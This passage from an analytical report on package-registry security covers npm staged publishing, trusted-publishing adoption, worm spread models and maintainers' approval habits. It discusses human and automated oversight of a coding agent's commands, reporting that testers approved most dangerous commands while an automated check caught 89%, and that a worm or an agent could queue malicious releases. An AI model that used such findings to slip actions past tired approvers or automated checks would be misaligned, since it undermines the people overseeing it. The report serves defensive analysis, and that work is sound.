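Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have either turned approval prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Many users also have a standing rule that allows every Python or Node.js command. This rule is broader than it looks, because a Python program can start any other program, including npm.

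On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its automated check on the agent's actions, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so many users no longer see a prompt for most commands. An organisation can add actions that the check must never allow, even if a user asks for them, and it would be sensible to include publishing a package. Such a rule helps against an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it does not stop a worm that runs outside Claude Code.

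### How carefully do people look?

According to Anthropic's article, which has the best available evidence on approval habits, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show how carefully they review the prompts, because most of the commands are probably harmless and deserve approval.

In one experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task with an agent, and at one point the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

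The people added almost nothing to the automated check. It missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was making the case for auto mode. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ines does. People might be more careful when approving a release than a command, because releases are rarer, carry the maintainer's name and require a second factor. But they might also be less careful, because a maintainer sees only a name, a version number and a fingerprint unless they open the archive, whereas the testers could read the dangerous command in the prompt.

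People may pay more attention to requests that are rarer and more important. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They may want the task done differently, so this rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does show that they read the plans.

### A worm in the approval queue

In a hypothetical outbreak, a worm steals credentials from 20 maintainers who each look after five packages. All 100 packages accept only staged releases. The worm queues an infected version of each one, and npm's scan doesn't detect the worm.

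If all 20 maintainers check their queues, they find releases they never started and reject them, so no user installs those releases. The maintainers also learn that somebody has their credentials, which they might not have noticed for days if the worm had published directly.

Suppose 19 of the 20 maintainers check what they are approving and one approves by habit. npm says it is introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with a single second factor. The careless maintainer selects all five infected versions and publishes them with one touch of a security key. In the earlier model, each live package leads to ten further attempts to publish. If one attempt in 20 still succeeds, R is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out at an average of about ten packages, including those five.

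The number of infected packages released depends heavily on which maintainer is careless. If one of the 20 maintainers looks after 81 packages and the others have one each, a single touch by that person releases 81 infected packages. Two batches would be enough to approve all 141 @servicetitan packages that ChainDrop infected.

In the third case, every maintainer has automated the approval, perhaps with a script that calculates one-time codes. All 100 versions go live as soon as the scan ends. R returns to 10, and the queue delays each round by only a few minutes.

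The outbreak in this model grows if more than one approval in ten is careless. If maintainers approved releases as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, 86% of attempts would succeed and R would be about 8.6. Maintainers would probably do better than that, because a release nobody started is easier to notice than one bad command among fifty. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ fairly described staged publishing as "a reduction in spread rate", though the size of the reduction depends on how carefully maintainers approve releases.

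The queue also slows the worm, an effect the model omits. ChainDrop needed under four hours in total, and many maintainers would be asleep or at work for that long. Even those who would have approved the release by habit might hear about the outbreak first.

### What an approver can usefully check

No maintainer can read everything in a built package. Build tools often squeeze code into a few very long lines, and correcting one line of source can change many lines of output. But Ines can learn a lot without reading the whole archive.

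An approver can most easily check whether she started a release. That is enough to stop a worm that uploads at random times. The check fails if the malware waits for her to start a release, as it could in a release job like TanStack's, or if an agent has changed the code beforehand.

The approver can also have a program list the differences between the queued version and the last release. Cline's unexpected install script or the new dependency in axios would have stood out in a short list, even to someone who couldn't follow the rest of the code.

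Comparing the package with its source is a stronger check. Ines, or a separate CI service, rebuilds version 1.5.1 from the reviewed source on a clean machine and compares the fingerprint with the one in the queue. If they match, nothing altered the package between the source and the queue, unless both builds used the same infected tool. This check needs a reproducible build, which many projects don't have, and it can't catch malicious code in the source. Somebody has to find that when reviewing the change, as the maintainer did in the AISI case.

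The approval page, as npm describes it, doesn't include either comparison. A project can run them in CI and send Ines the result, but she should read it on a device the agent can't reach. An AI model could also summarise the differences, though it shouldn't be the agent that wrote the change. Anthropic's experiment suggests that an automated check would catch more than a tired person. Ines's approval is still useful because only she can say whether she meant to release anything.

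### Frequent releases, single approvers and urgent fixes

Maintainers of a project that publishes every night would have to approve 365 releases a year, and they would soon approve them without looking. To avoid this, the project can publish nightly builds under a separate package name, as Khan advised Cline to do, and allow direct publishing only for that package. Maintainers then approve only the main package's releases, which are infrequent enough for them to keep checking each one.

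npm's queue needs only one approver, so one careless or compromised maintainer is enough to release a bad version. Projects with several maintainers can combine the two gates: a colleague approves the job on GitHub, and Ines approves the finished package on npm. An attacker would then need to get past two people on two services. But two inattentive people are still a weak check. If each refused 13.6% of bad releases, independently of the other, together they would stop only about 25%. Each would probably look less carefully, too, if they knew that somebody else was checking.

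A maintainer who works alone, like Ines, has no colleague to approve a release. She could instead use GitHub's wait timer, which delays a job by between one minute and 30 days. A delay of a few hours before each release would give her time to see a notification and cancel a release she didn't start.

Delay is a problem when quillcount has a security flaw that attackers are already using. The scan usually takes five minutes and the approval less than one, so most of the wait is for an approver. Adding a maintainer in another time zone shortens the wait but also creates another account for attackers to steal. If Ines is available, she can approve the fix herself or publish it from her laptop with her second factor. If the flaw becomes public while she is on a long flight, an agent with its own account could prepare the fix, test it and queue it by the time she lands, but users would still have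 to wait for her to approve it.

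## How many packages are protected, and what holds maintainers back?

Trusted publishing and npm's approval queue protect only the packages whose maintainers have set them up. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025. That is about 5% of the 928,948 PyPI packages that *two factor authentication across package registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists for August 2026. npm has six times as many packages, and GitHub does not appear to have published a count of those that use trusted publishing.

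### What the adoption figures count

The available figures measure different things, and none of them measures downloads.

| Registry | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Over 50,000 | Projects using trusted publishing, end of 2025 |
| PyPI | Over 20% | Files uploaded through trusted publishing during 2025 |
| PyPI | Over 25% | The same, for October 2025 alone |
| PyPI | 17% | Uploads in 2025 that included an attestation |
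| npm | 51.4% | Popular, regularly updated packages with provenance attestations |
| npm | 25.9% | Randomly chosen, regularly updated packages with provenance attestations |
| npm, PyPI, crates.io, RubyGems | 2.0% to 6.6% | Packages whose latest version has an attestation or similar record |

Use of trusted publishing on PyPI has grown quickly. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) reports that 19,000 projects used it in November 2024. That number more than doubled over the following year or so. According to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025), only about 10% of the files uploaded in February 2024 came through trusted publishing. But uploads by other methods also grew, from about 217,000 that month to roughly 280,000 in October 2025, as total monthly uploads rose from 241,000 to 377,000.

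The share of files can differ from the share of releases because a project with compiled code may upload dozens of files for one version, one for each combination of operating system and Python version. A few such projects can noticeably raise the percentage of files.

GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) claims that trusted publishing covers "a large majority of npm publishers by CI provider". That majority includes everyone who uses a CI service npm accepts, whether or not they have set up trusted publishing.

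The two npm percentages in the table come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which sampled only packages with at least four releases in 29 months. In one of the samples, only about one in seven random candidates met that condition. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) measured adoption across four registries without that condition and found much lower figures. Most packages in a registry are old and rarely change, so the condition probably explains most of the gap between those figures and 25.9%.

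Attestations are also an imperfect indicator of trusted publishing. A maintainer can create one on npm while still publishing with a stored token, and a release from CircleCI has no attestation even when it uses trusted publishing. Some registries offer trusted publishing without attestations, according to Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026).

Nobody appears to have published a figure for staged publishing, which npm has offered only since May 2026.

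### How 20% of packages can mean 2% or 92% of installs

In a hypothetical registry of ten packages, one package has 910 installs a week and the other nine have 10 each. Two packages, or 20%, adopt trusted publishing. If one of them is the large package, the two account for 920 of the 1,000 weekly installs, or 92%. If both are small, they account for 2%.

RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, shows how much the two measures can differ. It requires 2FA from the owners of any package with over 180 million total downloads. thoughtbot's *Let's enable MFA for all Ruby gems* estimates that this covers about 370 of over 190,000 packages, or 0.2%. But together those packages must have at least 66 billion downloads.

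On npm, popular packages are about twice as likely as random ones to have attestations, but some of the very largest have none. *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing*, by the package risk-scoring service Commit, lists 25 of the largest and marks nine (36%) as having attestations. Those nine account for about 32% of the list's total downloads. Commit's summary gives 13 of 27 packages with attestations, which doesn't match its list. The packages without attestations included debug and chalk, which an attacker had infected in September 2025.

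### Packages that adopt trusted publishing but keep other routes open

A package can use trusted publishing and still accept tokens. Santos-Grueiro's samples contained 26 packages with a trusted publisher on crates.io, the Rust registry, and 18 of them refused tokens. After the 26 packages adopted trusted publishing, only three of their 519 releases used a token, so the eight that still accepted tokens could probably refuse them with little disruption.

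Nobody outside GitHub can make the same count for npm, because npm's public records don't show whether a token or a logged-in maintainer published a version. But of 188 packages, mostly on npm and PyPI, that had released a stable version with an attestation, 19 later released a stable version without one. This suggests their maintainers had left another way to publish enabled.

Such exceptions make it harder for users to protect themselves. The installer pnpm has an optional setting that refuses to install a version if an earlier version had stronger evidence of its origin. Santos-Grueiro turned it on and tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Sixteen failed, 14 of them because of one release of semver, a package for comparing version numbers. A maintainer had published that release by hand in 2023 to fix a security flaw in an old version.

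Users could instead rebuild a package from its source and compare the result with the published version. Solarin and colleagues tried to automate this. For npm packages without attestations, their program completed the comparison for 50.9%, and 52.9% of those matched apart from harmless details, so it could verify about 27% overall. It verified about 53% of npm packages with attestations. Most of that difference came from better build practices in projects that use attestations, since the information in the attestations added only 1.5 percentage points.

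### What the four registries offer

| | PyPI | npm | crates.io | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages, August 2026 | 928,948 | 5,745,146 | 325,536 | 211,106 |
| Trusted publishing since | April 2023 | July 2025 | July 2025 | December 2023 |
| Mandatory 2FA | For every account, but not for each upload | For every release, unless a token skips it | No rule of its own; accounts depend on GitHub logins | For owners of packages with over 180 million downloads |
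| Token limits | Can cover one project; traditionally valid until revoked | Write tokens last at most 90 days; owners can refuse tokens | Owners can refuse tokens | Some automation keys skip 2FA, though RubyGems is restricting this |
| Approval step | None | Staged publishing | None | None |

crates.io is stricter than its 2FA row suggests. According to Bieniek's *crates.io* (2026), it refuses trusted publishing from two GitHub triggers with a record of security incidents, including the one that attackers used against TanStack.

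PyPI does not yet have an approval step, and Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, expects none before 2027. In June 2026, a discussion began about separating staged releases from the larger draft proposal that contains them.

None of these registry rules covers software that people download directly from GitHub, where anyone with write access to a repository can create a release and attach program files to it.

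The Go programming language works in a similar way. Nesbitt counts 2.3 million Go packages, more than twice as many as on PyPI, and none of them has a registry account. Go's download service fetches each version from the developers' code repository. If Ines had written quillcount in Go, an agent could release a new version by pushing a tag, and no registry would require a second factor or an approval.

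### CI services that registries don't accept

In September 2025, npm accepted trusted publishing only from GitHub Actions and GitLab's hosted service. Gooding reported complaints from maintainers whose companies used other services, such as Jenkins and Buildkite, or ran their own CI servers. npm added CircleCI in April 2026 and plans to accept servers that projects run themselves, but doesn't yet.

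PyPI also accepts Google Cloud and ActiveState, and was reviewing CircleCI in mid-2026, according to Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*. Companies that run their own copy of GitLab can use trusted publishing on PyPI too, but only through a beta test, and PyPI's staff set up each company by hand. Registries have a reason to add services slowly, because each one is another party whose signed statements can authorise a release.

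Some developers dislike having to depend on a few large companies. When PyPI introduced attestations in 2024, a user complained in the forum thread *PyPI now supports digital attestations* that even the manual method required GitHub Actions. PyPI has since extended attestations to all the CI services it accepts for trusted publishing.

Developers depend on GitHub more on crates.io, because it is the only way to log in. If Ines lost her GitHub account, she could still log in to npm and publish by hand, but a Rust developer who lost theirs could not log in to crates.io. In May 2026, the Rust project accepted a plan to give crates.io its own usernames, as a first step towards other login methods, according to Rust Blog's *crates.io development update* (2026).

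### Projects with dozens or hundreds of packages

Setting up trusted publishing takes a few minutes per package, but some maintainers look after hundreds of packages. Samuel Attard, who helps maintain the application framework Electron, told GitHub that Electron's developers would have to move more than 50. The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing More Securely on npm*, written in late 2025, gave the package-by-package setup as one reason not to recommend trusted publishing yet for high-value packages.

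GitHub responded in February 2026 with the `npm trust` command, which GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) describes as a way to configure many packages at once. A maintainer writes a short script that runs the command for each package. In September, npm also raised the limit on trusted workflows from one per package to ten, which removed one reason to keep a token.

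npm's newer 48-hour rule makes bulk setup less useful. A maintainer who registers 300 packages in one afternoon must release 300 new versions within two days, many of them with no changes, or the unused registrations expire.

### Expiring tokens and a second factor in CI

Projects that can't use trusted publishing now have to replace their npm tokens at least every 90 days. Claburn (2026), in *Npm registry sets stage for more secure package publishing*, reports that the change has gone badly because tokens tend to expire at inconvenient times. If one expires while a project is releasing several packages that depend on each other, users may get new versions of some and old versions of the rest.

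Jordan Harband, a maintainer quoted by Gooding, doubted that shorter token lifetimes would have prevented any real attack, because most thieves use a token as soon as they steal it. The Cline release a few months later was an exception. Another developer, Eric Cornelissen, warned that people who must constantly create new tokens will save time by giving them more access than they need, and asked for a button that renews a token with the same limits.

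Wesley Todd's complaint was that GitHub's plan offered no way to use 2FA in CI. Staged publishing has since filled that gap.

### Settings that a thief can reverse

Attard also argued that once a package adopts trusted publishing, its maintainers should need help from npm's support staff to turn it off. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can turn it off and publish as before. The OpenJS Foundation raised the same problem.

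npm has only partly solved it, because the second factor it requires for such changes doesn't stop a thief who controls that factor too. A permanent switch would also have costs. If quillcount's CI service closed down, Ines would be unable to release a security fix until npm's staff answered. Santos-Grueiro suggests delaying such changes and recording them in a public log, which would give other people time to notice an attack.

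### Unpaid work on both sides

Many maintainers do this work in their spare time, and it mainly benefits the people who install their packages. Registries can make it easier. Before PyPI made 2FA mandatory, for example, it gave away 4,000 hardware keys to maintainers of important projects.

But registries are short of staff too. PyPI has one full-time employee for safety and security, and volunteers maintain the GitHub workflow component that most simplifies trusted publishing there. Bieniek expects that adding support for Codeberg, a non-profit code host, to crates.io will be straightforward, and invites readers to contribute it.

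GitHub originally planned to let npm maintainers adopt trusted publishing at their own pace, and decided to push harder only after the first Shai-Hulud worm. The Python package LiteLLM, which lets programs use many AI models, likewise adopted attestations only after attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions in 2026. Larson counts 119,000 downloads of those versions before PyPI quarantined them.

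### What a worm can do with the packages that remain

A worm can spread without defeating trusted publishing if enough packages still accept stolen tokens. How much partial adoption slows it depends on which packages are protected. In the earlier example of an uneven registry, one package in a hundred runs on 18,020 machines, the others run on 20 each, and R is 10. If only the widely used packages become impossible to infect, R falls to 0.99 and the outbreak eventually dies out. If only the others do, R is still 9.

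This favours stricter rules for a small number of popular packages. Adventures in Nodeland proposes requiring a second maintainer to approve releases of high-impact packages, such as the top 0.1% by downloads. On npm that would be roughly 5,700 packages, few enough for GitHub to contact every maintainer.

Protecting less popular packages still matters. If Ines blocks publishing with tokens only for quillcount, a worm may still infect her other 29 packages, and one of their few users may be able to publish a popular package.

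Santos-Grueiro examined 1,654 npm packages that attackers infected between April 2023 and September 2026. Only 17.5% had used trusted publishing or provenance before the attack. This doesn't prove that attackers avoid protected packages, since most npm packages use neither. The share of infected packages that had used either one also ranged from 0.8% to 97.7% among the five largest campaigns. But attackers published only 119 of the 4,229 malicious versions through a project's own trusted workflow.

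Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI. Refusing tokens for these packages would have stopped the 20 releases for which the attacker had only a token, but not the other 21, because there the attacker controlled a maintainer's account.

Users can reduce their own risk without waiting for maintainers to close these routes. Half of the 41 releases were online for about three hours or less, and an installer that strictly refused versions less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41, whatever safeguards the packages had.
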